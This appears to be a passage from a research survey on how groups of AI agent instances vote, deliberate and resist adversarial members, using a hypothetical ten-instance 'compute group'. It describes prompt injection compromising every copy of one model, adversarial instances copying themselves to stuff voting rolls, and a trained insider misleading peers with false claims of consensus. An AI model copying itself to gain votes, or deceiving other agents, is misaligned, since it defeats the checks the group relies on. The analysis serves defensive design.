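Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote using various models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

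Voting eliminated the faults that only one program had, but it left a fault that many programs shared. One program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two good programs can always outvote it. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. Nearly all the others failed on about 419 inputs, because at least two of their members had made the same mistake. Many of the agents made this mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

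### One attack on every copy

Copies of one model can make the same mistake by chance, and an attacker can also look for an input that causes one. Suppose a group of ten instances is designed to tolerate up to three adversaries. An attacker plants a text that all ten will read, and it has a 10% chance of turning any given instance into an adversary. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that four or more turn is about 1.3%. If the copies all react in the same way, there is a 10% chance that all ten turn. The group is therefore about eight times as likely to fail in the second case, although the average number of adversaries is one in both.

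The attacker may also improve those odds by practising on its own copy of the model, without the group seeing any failed attempts. Once it finds a text that works, adding more copies to the group doesn't help. Knight and Leveson mention a similar hardware failure, in which an aircraft crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Compromise can spread from one agent to instances that never read the planted text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes how a malicious document can also corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later.

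Whether the number of adversaries, f, keeps growing depends on how quickly operators detect and repair compromised instances. If each compromised instance turns more than one other on average before operators repair it, f tends to grow, and if it turns fewer than one, the outbreak dies out. A fixed limit on f is therefore an assumption about the whole system, including what the instances read, whose messages they trust and how quickly someone can restore a clean copy. For copies of one model, there may be no limit below n, the total number of instances, that an operator can guarantee. It would be more realistic to estimate how likely f is to exceed three.

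The group could reduce that probability by limiting which instances read outside documents. If only three of the ten can read them, a planted text can directly compromise at most three instances, too few to reach a threshold of seven votes. But the other seven then depend on the readers' summaries, which may omit important facts or pass on the attack.

### Mixing model families

Another remedy is to build the group from different models. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) designs a review process for AI agents and describes agents on one model as correlated draws from the same distribution. The process keeps votes sealed until everyone has voted. In a simulation, this was its most valuable feature and added more than eight percentage points of precision. But the simulated agents were simple behavioural types, and sealed votes can't stop copies from independently giving the same answer.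 Johnson relies on open participation to attract agents with different models and leaves unresolved how to ensure that diversity.

The number of model families a group needs depends on its threshold for passing a vote. Suppose one attack can turn every member of a model family but no one else. The ten-member compute group, with a threshold of seven, can tolerate three adversaries, so no family can have more than three votes. That takes at least four families, for example with three, three, two and two members.

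Even four families protect the group only if attacks on them are mostly independent. Suppose each provider has a 5% chance of being compromised. A group of identical copies then has a 5% chance of losing all its members. With four independent providers, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 19%, but the group can survive losing one. The chance that two or more are compromised, giving the attacker at least four members, is only about 1.4%. Much of this benefit would disappear if one attack worked on several families. The overlap in their ordinary errors gives some reason to worry about this, but the studies above measured only mistakes, not how often an attack on one family would work on another.

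Mixing models may also mean accepting weaker members. In the experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, the best pair of models produced correct solutions 97% of the time, while the stronger of the two did so 98% of the time alone. On one of Kohli's other tests, the nine-model panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. Diversity may therefore lower overall accuracy when the average model in a group is much worse than the best one. But operators need questions with known answers to identify the best model, and a group that always follows it has no protection if an attacker compromises that model.

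Choosing model families carefully matters more than having many of them. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same questions. Nogueira and colleagues found one pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, that achieved 69% of the possible improvement with five programs, compared with 44% for mixed models in general. An operator could measure how often models failed together on past decisions and choose ones that fail on different decisions, but this would reveal little about new attacks.

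A limit on votes per family also requires someone to verify which model each member runs on. Otherwise an attacker could enter ten copies of one model under four different names.

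## Who gets a vote when participants can be copied?

The compute group has ten votes because ten instances are running. If instance 7 starts three copies of itself on Sunday night, thirteen instances turn up to vote on Monday. Under "one member, one vote", instance 7 could now have either one vote or four, and we can't apply the rule until somebody decides what counts as a member.

The four main candidates for a vote are the instance, the model, the operator (the person or company that runs the instances) and the principal (the person or organisation that an instance works for). Suppose the ten instances all run on one model, two companies operate five instances each, and the instances work for three customers in total. The group has ten votes if each instance gets one, one if each model does, two if each operator does, and three if each principal does.

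Giving each instance a vote is simplest, but it lets anyone who can start a process create voters. One vote per model removes the incentive to make copies and fits the evidence that copies share many of their mistakes, but it leaves a group of copies with a single vote. An attacker could also retrain a model slightly and enter the result as a new one. Votes for operators or principals are harder to multiply, because nobody can copy a company or a person in seconds. But the instances would then vote as delegates, which is closer to humans governing through AI than to instances governing themselves.

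### Copies and political equality

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider this problem for a whole society. They explore what would follow if digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious and have interests of their own, had at least the moral status of humans. If every such mind can vote and reproduce freely, those that copy themselves fastest could soon become an enormous majority and control welfare payments and property. Humans can have both political equality and the freedom to reproduce partly because they reproduce slowly.

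Shulman and Bostrom argue for changing the rules by comparing digital minds with humans. If people could make exact duplicates of themselves, countries would probably amend their constitutions so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible amendment would make creators share their vote with their copies. If we would accept such a rule for humans, they argue, it may be acceptable for digital minds too. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively claim that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds.

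This seems to conflict with the principle, proposed in both papers, that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status however they came into existence. Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, and that limiting the political power of illegal copies reduces the incentive to make them. Their reply is more convincing for a copy made yesterday to win a vote than for one that has lived its own life for ten years. Under vote sharing, the older copy would still have only a fraction of a vote because of its ancestry.

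The compute group can leave that question open because it votes to divide processor hours well. Vote sharing would suit it, and instance 7 and its three copies would each get a quarter of a vote, but somebody has to know who copied whom. The rule also needs a starting date. Without one, all thirteen instances would count as copies of one model and share a single vote equally, so instance 7 and its copies would hold four-thirteenths of the total instead of a tenth.

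The group could instead fix the number of seats at ten, so that a new instance can vote only when an old one leaves. An adversary would then gain by shutting down a faithful instance and putting its own copy in the empty seat.

### Three copies against a safe threshold

Suppose three of the ten instances are adversaries and a proposal needs seven yes votes, the only passing threshold that is both safe and within the faithful members' reach. The adversaries then start copying themselves and get the copies onto the roll:

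| Copies added | Members | Adversaries | Lowest safe threshold | Highest threshold the faithful members can reach alone | Faithful votes the adversaries need if the threshold stays at seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 11 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 13 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 1 |

A single copy puts the adversaries over the limit, because the group of ten already had three, the most it could tolerate. With three copies, the adversaries can pass any proposal by misleading one faithful member. If the rule requires 70% of the members instead of seven votes, the threshold rises to ten votes, and the adversaries can block every proposal.

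A group that started with only one adversary could survive three copies of it by raising the voting threshold to nine. To know to do this, the group would have to notice that its list of voters had grown and suspect that copying was the reason.

### Telling one participant from several

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines whether participants in a computer network can keep fake members off the roll by themselves. Participants see only identities, such as cryptographic keys, and have to work out whether two of them belong to different entities, such as real machines. The paper concludes that without a central authority on identity, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. Its model otherwise favors the defenders, since every message arrives within a known time and reaches everyone.

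Without an authority, two participants can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone. A member might, for example, send each identity a different puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve but very little to check. Douceur proved four limits on such tests, which would affect the compute group as follows:

- **Unequal resources.** An attacker with six times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can pass as six members. If last week's vote gave 300 hours to instance 7 and 50 to the weakest member, instance 7 could do this.
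- **Tests at different times.** The group has to test everyone at once. Otherwise an attacker can solve one puzzle after another with the same computing power and present any number of identities.
- **Vouching.** Members could accept newcomers that other members vouch for. But if three vouchers are enough, three adversaries can admit as many fake members as they like. Requiring four vouchers helps only until the adversaries have enough computing power to pass as four members themselves.
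- **Vouching at different times.** Suppose three vouchers are enough and nine faithful members run their tests separately. Even a weak adversary can use one name with the first three, another with the next three and a third with the last three. Each name then has three honest vouchers.

Douceur was concerned with large networks, and a group of ten might be able to test everyone at once. Unequal resources are a harder problem for AI instances, which may differ widely in the computing power they can use, and in the compute group the instances are voting on those differences.

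### Rules under which extra votes never help

Another approach is to let participants vote as often as they like, but under a false-name-proof rule, meaning one where extra votes never benefit the person casting them. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof but not false-name-proof, because a second ballot can tip the result.

Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* identifies every rule that is false-name-proof, never gives a voter a reason to abstain, and treats all options alike. Such a rule picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise it draws two options at random and adopts the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin between them if the voters disagree.

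When there are only two options, even a vote of 100 to 1 can therefore end in a coin toss, as Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*. Under this rule, an adversary in the compute group wouldn't need any copies to give the worse plan an even chance. It would only have to vote against the plan that the other nine members want.

Conitzer's definition also covers extra ballots that differ from the voter's own. This may seem too strict for exact copies, which would often vote the same way as the original. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) studied a weaker requirement in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, that casting extra identical ballots never helps a voter. They found that no deterministic rule can meet it while also treating all options alike and never giving voters a reason to stay away.

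If a voting rule ensures that an identical extra ballot can't help the voter who casts it, and that taking part can't hurt a voter, then an identical extra ballot can't change the result. Nine votes to one must therefore have the same result as one to one. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that such a rule must also treat all voters alike, so at one to one it can't choose without favouring one of the options.

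They also describe an exception for decisions in which each member judges every item in a set on its own merits. The group can approve an item if at least one member wants it, or only if all members do. If the items are jobs to run on Monday, a single adversary can add any job under the first rule and veto any job under the second.

Better rules are possible if extra votes cost something. In Wagman and Conitzer's model, each voter gets one free vote and pays c for each additional one, and getting their preferred option is worth 1 to them. With two options, the best rule picks the leading option with probability 1/2 + c × (its lead in votes), capped at 1, except that a unanimous choice always wins. An extra vote raises that probability by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. If c is 0.1, a plan that leads by seven votes to three wins 90% of the time. In very large groups, close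 votes become rare and the rule almost always selects the majority's choice.

Coalitions weaken this result, because several voters can share the cost of an extra vote that benefits them all. The best rule that withstands coalitions gives the same seven-to-three plan only about a 60% chance of winning. Even as the group grows without limit, the rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time if c is still 0.1 and each voter is between one-third and two-thirds likely to prefer a given option.

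For AI instances, c, the effort needed to get an extra vote, may be close to zero. Wagman and Conitzer had in mind the effort of opening another e-mail account, while an instance may be able to copy itself with one command. Their analysis also assumes that voters weigh this effort against the benefit of an extra vote, which an adversary may not do.

### Favouring the status quo

Conitzer's result covers only rules that treat all options alike, so it doesn't apply to the raised threshold in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, which favours the status quo. The threshold doesn't remove the incentive to create fake voters. But as long as fake voters hold less than a third of the votes, they can't force through a change that most genuine voters oppose or block one that all genuine voters support.

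Absences lower that limit. Meir and colleagues prove that a group can have both guarantees only if three times the fake share plus twice the absent share is less than 1. In a group of ten with one adversary, three faithful members can be absent. With two adversaries, only one can be absent, and with three, every faithful member has to vote.

Random absences do less harm, because the members who vote are likely to resemble those who don't. In a large population, the absent share then counts only once in the formula, so with 10% fake voters the limit on absences rises from 35% to 70%. An adversary could make absences non-random by keeping particular instances busy, for example by breaking the tests they are responsible for.

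The group also needs an estimate of how many voters are fake. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample, such as by looking at voters' Facebook profiles. A copy of an instance may look exactly like the original, so the compute group would have to check records of who started each process. The estimate is useful only while the share of fake voters stays stable. With three adversaries among ten, one more copy of an adversary puts the group over the limit, so these rules need something else to restrict copying.

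### Votes by stake or computing power

Some systems avoid the problem by counting something that copying doesn't multiply. If members vote in proportion to a deposit, an instance that divides a 30-hour deposit among four copies still has 30 hours' worth of votes. Weighting votes by computing power works similarly. It builds the inequality in resources that Douceur described into the voting rule, so an instance with six times the resources gets six times the votes.

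The capture of Beanstalk in April 2022 shows how voting by stake can fail, despite the common argument that the members with the most to lose will vote most carefully. Beanstalk is a set of blockchain programs that issue a currency meant to hold a steady value, and its token holders voted on changes to the programs. An emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority put a proposal into effect after 24 hours.

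On April 17, after the wait was over, an attacker took out a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations of this kind, puts the loan at about $1 billion and reports that it gave the attacker a two-thirds majority. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) puts the attacker's share of the votes at 80%. The attacker used these votes to carry out the proposal, repaid the loan and kept the rest. Morris (2022) puts the total loss at $182 million, while Beanstalk Farms (2022), the development team, counted about $76 million in stolen user assets, excluding Beanstalk's own.

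The attacker used valid votes. Beanstalk had a waiting period for proposals but let people vote with new tokens immediately, so the attacker controlled the outcome with very little at stake. Counting only tokens held since before the proposal would have prevented this attack, but not one by someone who bought tokens before making the proposal. Beanstalk responded by adding a wallet that requires signatures from several people, so its users now have to trust those people.

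*SoK* observes that takeovers are especially attractive when an organisation's treasury is worth a lot compared with its votes. The compute group could easily create this situation. If ten instances deposit 20 hours each, an attacker who acquires 140 of those 200 hours controls the division of 1,000 hours every week. Giving votes in proportion to current allotments could be even worse, since the winners of one vote would have more votes in the next. Weighting votes by computing power would allow a version of the flash loan, in which an attacker rents extra machines just for the vote.

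### Who issues the identities?

If the group wants equal votes for distinct members, someone has to certify that the members are distinct. Operators could do this for their own instances. That would keep outsiders from adding members, but a dishonest operator could certify as many instances as it liked. The group could limit votes per operator, but it would then need to know whether two companies had the same owner. In AgentCity, the registrar certifies members.

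An agent identifier is a lasting label that other members can check, such as a cryptographic key linked to a record of who operates the agent. It can show that the member voting today is the one that voted last week, but not that two members are different. Douceur noted that most research on electronic identity had studied whether identities last and resist forgery, not whether they are distinct. An instance might obtain two identifiers, or a copy might inherit its original's key and vote with it. A key built into a chip is harder to copy, but it identifies a machine, which can run many instances.

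Identifiers can also help a group assign penalties, but an instance may not care about losing its vote or even being shut down. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that when members of a group would sacrifice themselves for a common goal, sanctions could be directed at the group's goals or at whoever created its members. An identifier that leads back to an operator would make the second option possible.

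Each arrangement requires trust in somebody:

| Basis for votes | What an extra copy gains | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | Nothing, if it only divides an existing deposit | Whoever records deposits and decides when they start to count |
| Computing power | Nothing, if it only divides existing computing power | Whoever measures computing power and can detect short-term rentals |
| Instances that operators certify | A vote, if its operator certifies it | Every operator |
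| One vote per operator | Nothing | Whoever checks that the operators are independent |
| Instances with registered identifiers | A vote, if it gets its own identifier | The registrar and whoever protects the keys |

A group may depend on an authority without realising it. Douceur gives the example of a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocated those addresses to stop one computer from posing as many. An unrelated proposal to add a privacy feature to internet addresses would have removed much of that protection.

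The compute group already depends on the software that starts its instances. That software could issue one voting key to each of the original ten and none to processes that members start themselves. It would have to keep each key where other instances couldn't read it, and whoever administered the software could still add voters. The instances couldn't vote on whether to trust that administrator, because they would need a list of eligible voters before voting.

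## Does discussion before the vote help the faithful members or the adversary?

Once the compute group has a fixed list of voters, its members must decide whether to talk before they vote. Discussion lets instance 3 tell the others what the crash log contains. It is also the obvious way for adversaries to win votes. If the threshold is seven, three adversaries can pass a bad plan only if four faithful members vote with them.

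### When talk carries information

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a well-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. When the two want somewhat different things, the sender in equilibrium reveals only a range that contains the truth.

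For example, suppose instance 7 is self-interested and knows how many hours its job needs. As far as the others know, any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. They want to grant exactly what the job needs, while instance 7 wants 10 hours more. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the difference between the hours granted and the hours it wants. If the others believed exact figures, instance 7 would always add 10, so they can't take an exact figure at face value.

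The other instances can believe a rough statement of how many hours the job needs. Instance 7 says either "under 30" or "over 30", and the others grant the middle of that range, which is 15 or 65 hours. If the job needs exactly 30 hours, instance 7 wants 40, which is equally far from both grants. If the job needs less, instance 7 prefers the smaller grant, and if the job needs more, it prefers the larger one, so it has no reason to lie.

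Instance 7 can credibly distinguish at most two ranges in this example. If it wanted only one extra hour, it could distinguish seven. If it wanted 25 or more extra hours, the others would learn nothing from what it said. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better in the most informative equilibrium as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024) cover the two extreme cases. If the sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything. If their interests are directly opposed, neither does better than it would if the sender's messages carried no information.

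Adversaries are close to the second extreme, so faithful members would ignore any adversary they could identify. Since they don't know who the adversaries are, they have to discount what everyone says. Suppose three of the ten instances are adversaries, and a member makes a claim that listeners had thought equally likely to be true or false. If faithful members always tell the truth and adversaries always lie, a faithful listener should now give the claim a probability of about 67%, because six of the other nine members are faithful. With four adversaries, the probability falls to about 56%.

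The other instances can't tell whether instance 3 is an adversary, so they should discount its account of the crash log even when it is honest. Adversaries therefore make discussion less useful even if they stay silent. The group can avoid this loss when members can check a claim themselves, for example by opening the log.

### How the voting rule affects honesty

Even faithful members can have a reason to misreport what they know if they disagree about how much evidence a decision needs. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) show in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* that the voting rule affects whether they have such a reason. Their example is a jury of three, but it applies equally to three instances deciding whether to cancel a long job that may be faulty.

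Three instances have each read a different log, and each log is right 80% of the time. A cautious instance would cancel the job only if all three logs show a fault, while a quick one would cancel if even one does. Before voting, each instance reports what its log showed, without knowing which type the others are.

Suppose cancelling requires all three votes, and a quick instance has read a log that shows no fault. This instance never loses by falsely reporting a fault. The lie can change the outcome only when the other two logs show faults and at least one of the other instances is cautious, and in that case the quick instance wants to cancel anyway. If the other two logs turn out to be clean, it can vote no and keep the job running.

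Under majority rule, the same lie is risky. It still helps if the other two instances are cautious and both saw a fault. But if both are quick and saw clean logs, the false report makes them cancel a job all three would have wanted to keep. With logs this reliable, honesty is the best policy for both types, according to the paper's formula, as long as the chance that another member is cautious is between about 36% and 64%.

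Members must be uncertain about each other's types for a voting rule to ensure full sharing. Austen-Smith and Feddersen cite an earlier result by Coughlan that if members are known to have different standards, no voting rule can ensure that they share everything they know. *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007) finds that honest discussion is possible only if members of every type are optimistic that most of the group is of their own type. Adversaries who know they are a minority can't meet this condition. Odora, in *Deliberation and Voting*, finds that when voters' interests partly conflict, honest discussion is not an equilibrium under any voting rule in a large enough electorate.

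If three adversaries in the compute group vote against everything, a proposal can reach the threshold of seven only if all seven faithful members support it. Each faithful member then has a veto, which no single member would otherwise have. Faithful members with different standards therefore have the same reason to exaggerate the case for a change as they would under a unanimity rule.

*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) concludes that if members can talk in any way they like before voting, every voting rule short of unanimity allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. This seems to make the choice among those rules unimportant. The members can settle the decision during the discussion and then all vote for it. Nobody gains by voting differently, because no single vote can change the result.

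This argument covers only one defector at a time. If the compute group agrees on a plan and three adversaries then vote against it, the plan passes with a threshold of seven and fails with a threshold of eight. Gerardi and Yariv also leave out members who would back one option whatever the evidence, and note that courts try to screen out such jurors. A compute group can't screen its members this way when the adversaries are hidden.

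### What debate adds to a vote

These theories assume members who work out what each message is worth. Language models may not, so experiments are a better guide to how they respond to one another. Besides having five copies of a small model vote independently, Choi and colleagues had them debate. In each round, every copy read the others' answers and could revise its own, and the group voted at the end. Average accuracy across the seven tests was as follows:

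| Model | One copy | Vote without debate | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Debate lowered accuracy most on the tests where voting had helped most. In arithmetic, the Qwen copies' accuracy fell from 99% to 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after three, which is worse than one copy alone. Debate did slightly better than voting on a few tests, such as common sense (86% against 83%). A larger Qwen model did about equally well with either method on the two tests that Choi and colleagues gave it.

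They explain the results with a model in which an agent's belief works like an urn of balls. Suppose the urn holds ten balls, seven marked with the right answer and three with wrong ones. The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. It then hears five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball to the urn for each. If all five agents start with the same mix of balls, 3.5 of those answers are right on average. The urn then holds 15 balls, with an average of 10.5 marked with the right answer, so the agent still has a 70% chance of answering correctly.

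Choi and colleagues prove that this expected chance stays the same in every round, as long as an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it hears from. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. Some debates move toward the truth and others away from it, and these shifts cancel out on average. In this model, the gain over a single agent comes from the vote.

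A vote after debate can be worse than a vote before it, because agents who have heard the same answers tend to make the same mistakes.

In the urn model, an adversary makes faithful agents less accurate because it never updates. If one of the five agents always gives a wrong answer, a faithful agent's expected chance of being right falls from 70% to 65% after one round, 62% after two and 60% after three. The adversary doesn't need a good argument, because agents in the model count answers and ignore reasons.

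Choi and colleagues tried to make debate favor correct answers. When they stopped agents from abandoning correct answers, the Qwen copies averaged 83% accuracy after five rounds, but this requires knowing the correct answers in advance. They also tried two practical versions. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, and in the other they sometimes switched to the majority's answer. Both reached about 76% after two rounds, no better than voting without debate.

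However, the agents in these tests all had the same question and the same facts. In Gao's workload task, each member had a fact that the others lacked, and groups rarely succeeded unless members could explain their estimates. Discussion seems to help a lot when it spreads facts, but very little when members only compare opinions about facts they all have.

### Agreement without better answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree too readily. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, measured how often it makes debates fail. Of the debates that began with a disagreement in which at least one agent was right, they counted those that didn't end with every agent agreeing on the right answer. On common-sense questions, this failure rate was 82% for two copies of Qwen3-32B, 86% for two copies of Llama 3.3, and 43% for three copies of Qwen.

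Agents that often abandoned right answers also got high scores for sycophancy, with a correlation of 0.90. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the two measures overlap. The model that assigned the sycophancy scores was told to look for agents that changed their answers to match others without reasoning independently, and an agent that gives up a right answer for someone else's wrong one is likely to fit that description almost by definition.

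Yao and colleagues then wrote instructions for eight personalities, ranging from a "troublemaker" that thinks for itself to a "peacemaker" that values harmony above accuracy. The worst groups were usually full of peacemakers, and the best often mixed peacemakers and troublemakers. But the differences were small. Pairs of Qwen copies scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on the common-sense questions. Pairs of one Qwen and one Llama scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, and the best of these pairs had two troublemakers. Telling some members to be difficult is therefore unlikely to defend a group much.

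Having a judge read the debate and pick an answer helped more, cutting the failure rate from 82% to 41% for two Qwen copies. But this lets one member make the decision, and the gain doesn't justify that if the member might be an adversary.

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, shows that debate can also remove the warning signs of a mistake. Seven models from different providers judged whether computer programs were correct, first alone and then over three rounds in which each saw the others' verdicts and short extracts from their reasoning. Shu followed the 291 programs on which every model gave a readable verdict in every round:

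| | Before debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts | 39.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Correct majority verdicts | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs. Sixteen of those verdicts were split, so a careful observer would have known to check them. After three rounds of debate, the majority was wrong about 22 programs, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous, so no split vote would have prompted a check.

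Shu also tested whether an outside check could correct the panel. The check ran each program on a fifth of its test cases, and its result replaced one judge's vote. This could correct two wrong verdicts before debate but changed none after even one round, because the majorities were then too lopsided for a single vote to overturn.

Persuasion explains little of this agreement. When Shu asked the judges to reconsider without seeing any other verdicts, unanimity rose about 80% as much as it did with a full debate. Showing them the real verdicts without reasons raised that share to about 92%. Adding the reasons increased unanimity by only about four more percentage points.

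The other verdicts mostly affected which way the judges moved. In the real debate, 96% of the judges who changed their minds moved toward the majority they had seen. Shu also showed the judges made-up verdicts that had nothing to do with the program, and 90% of the changes went toward the made-up majority. Judges varied widely in how often they changed their minds. After the real debate, one changed less than 1% of its verdicts and another changed 26%.

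The 291 programs were easier than average, because judges gave unreadable answers more often on contested programs. Shu also used mostly small or older models and limited the length of their answers. Stronger models might give more weight to the reasons. A smaller test on mathematics problems showed the same jump in unanimity after one round.

In the compute group, adversaries may be able to sway faithful members just by stating their votes. If three adversaries announce the same position and two faithful members happen to share it, a sixth member sees five votes on one side before it has heard any reasons. A straw poll at the start of a discussion, as in Ruan and Zhang's design, would give adversaries this opportunity.

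The group would do better to share facts before the vote and opinions after it. For example, Instance 3 posts the crash log, everyone reads it, and each member casts a sealed ballot before anyone says how it plans to vote. If the ballots are close, the group knows the question needs a test or an outside check. It can still debate afterwards, but it should keep the first count and not treat later unanimity as confirmation.

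### One trained insider

The groups in these experiments only disagreed among themselves, whereas Ju and colleagues tested what happens when one member tries to mislead the rest. Three faithful agents running on Qwen3.5-9B debated multiple-choice questions with an insider that ran on a smaller model and argued for a particular wrong answer. After three rounds, the faithful agents alone decided the result by majority vote, so the insider could do harm only by changing their minds.

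The faithful agents gave the right answer 68.9% of the time without the insider and 25.4% with it. Most of the drop came from training the insider, since the same small model without training reduced accuracy only to 61.0%. The strongest attack from earlier research reduced it to 42.8%. Experiments that only instruct a model to be hostile may therefore greatly underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

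The trained insider offered derivations that seemed to lead to the wrong answer, asserted that answer confidently, and claimed that the group had already agreed on it. Claiming agreement exploits the pull toward a majority that Shu measured. In the compute group, an adversary could try the same tactic by posting "most of us now favour plan B" when nobody has counted.

In a second experiment, three faithful agents had to meet at one position on a line from 0 to 20 within ten rounds. They succeeded in 45.8% of games without the insider and 14.0% with it. A member that moved at random cut the rate to 30.4%, so part of the damage comes from having any uncooperative member.

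Ju and colleagues then tried four defences. Three filter messages. One trims extreme answers, another has each agent score the answers it receives (the Self-Anchored Consensus method of Lee and colleagues), and the third takes the agents' confidence into account. The fourth defence, adversarial training, trains the faithful agents on examples of the attack.

| Defence | Right answers, no insider | Right answers, with insider | Agreement on a position, no insider | Agreement on a position, with insider |
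|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| Trimming | 68.4% | 46.1% | does not apply | 23.3% |
| Scoring answers | 68.3% | 36.8% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| Confidence | 67.9% | 32.3% | 71.5% | 13.8% |
| Adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% | not tested | not tested |

The filters recovered at most half of the lost accuracy. They work best against messages that look wrong, but the insider's messages were well written and plausible. Scoring answers worked much better in the tests by Lee and colleagues, where the adversaries were cruder. In the position game, scoring also made it harder for the faithful agents to agree when there was no insider.

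Adversarial training restored almost all of the lost accuracy. The researchers exposed the faithful agents' model to the insider's attempts to persuade it, and trained it to prefer replies that kept the answer it had given when there was no insider. The trained agents also scored 68.1% instead of 42.8% against the strongest earlier attack, which they had never trained on.

This defence may have a drawback that the tests would not reveal. The training rewards an agent for sticking to the answer it would have given anyway. That is harmless when all the agents see the same question, and accuracy without an insider rose slightly. But an agent with this training might also be slow to listen to instance 3, which has a good reason to change the others' minds. Ju and colleagues did not run a test in which one faithful member has a decisive private fact and another member is lying, which would show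 whether training can teach agents to tell the two apart.

The researchers did not retrain the insider against any of the defences, so 68.8% is the result against an attacker unprepared for agents trained to resist it. They also didn't test several insiders working together, who could back up each other's false claims. The faithful agents were small models. In the position game, the attack was the strongest on four of six other models, but it had no effect on Gemma-3-12B.

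In the position game, the insider did the most damage when it could talk to everyone, did less when it could talk to only two of the others, and was ineffective when it could talk to only one. The compute group could therefore limit how many members any one instance can message privately, but this would also slow the spread of instance 3's news.

A simpler defence is to count the answers that members give before any discussion. In the debate experiment, the agents answered each question once before they saw any messages, so the insider could not have influenced those answers. The experiments by Choi and colleagues suggest that a group would lose little accuracy by skipping the debate, at least when no member has facts that the others need.

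### Conventions that nobody votes on

A group makes some of its most important choices without voting on them, such as what its words mean. The compute group might gradually come to use "tested" for code that has passed every test, or for code that has only run once without crashing. Adversaries who can shift that meaning can change what a proposal does without changing its text.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studies how social conventions form and change among LLM agents. In each step of its game, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last few encounters and doesn't know that it belongs to a larger population. Groups of 24 agents still settled on a single name.

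The researchers then added committed agents that always used a different name. These agents did not argue or vote, but once there were enough of them, everyone else switched to their name. For Llama-3-70B, 2% of the population could be enough, or about one agent in a group of 48, while the older Llama-2-70b could require 67%, a majority. Ashery and colleagues cite experiments with people in which the tipping point was about 25%.

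An agent's behaviour in its first few encounters suggests how repetition can have such an effect. After one encounter, an agent running on Llama-3.1-70B used the same name again 99% of the time if it had matched its partner, and switched 97% of the time if it had not. An agent that never switches therefore makes its partners more likely to adopt its choice.

The tipping point also depends on which name the group is using. Even when individual agents showed no initial preference between two names, groups tended to settle on one of them, and displacing that name took more committed agents than displacing the other. Llama-3.1-70B groups could abandon the weaker name without any committed agents. An operator who tests a group with one pair of conventions may therefore learn little about how secure another convention is.

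In these games, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed agents in networks where some had many more contacts than others. They simulated populations of up to 100,000 agents by using measurements of how four models respond to each possible memory, rather than querying a model at every step.

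With 10,000 agents in the most uneven network, the typical share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depended on where they were:

| Position of the committed agents | Median share needed |
|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 3% |
| Random positions | 16% |
| Least-connected positions | 35% |

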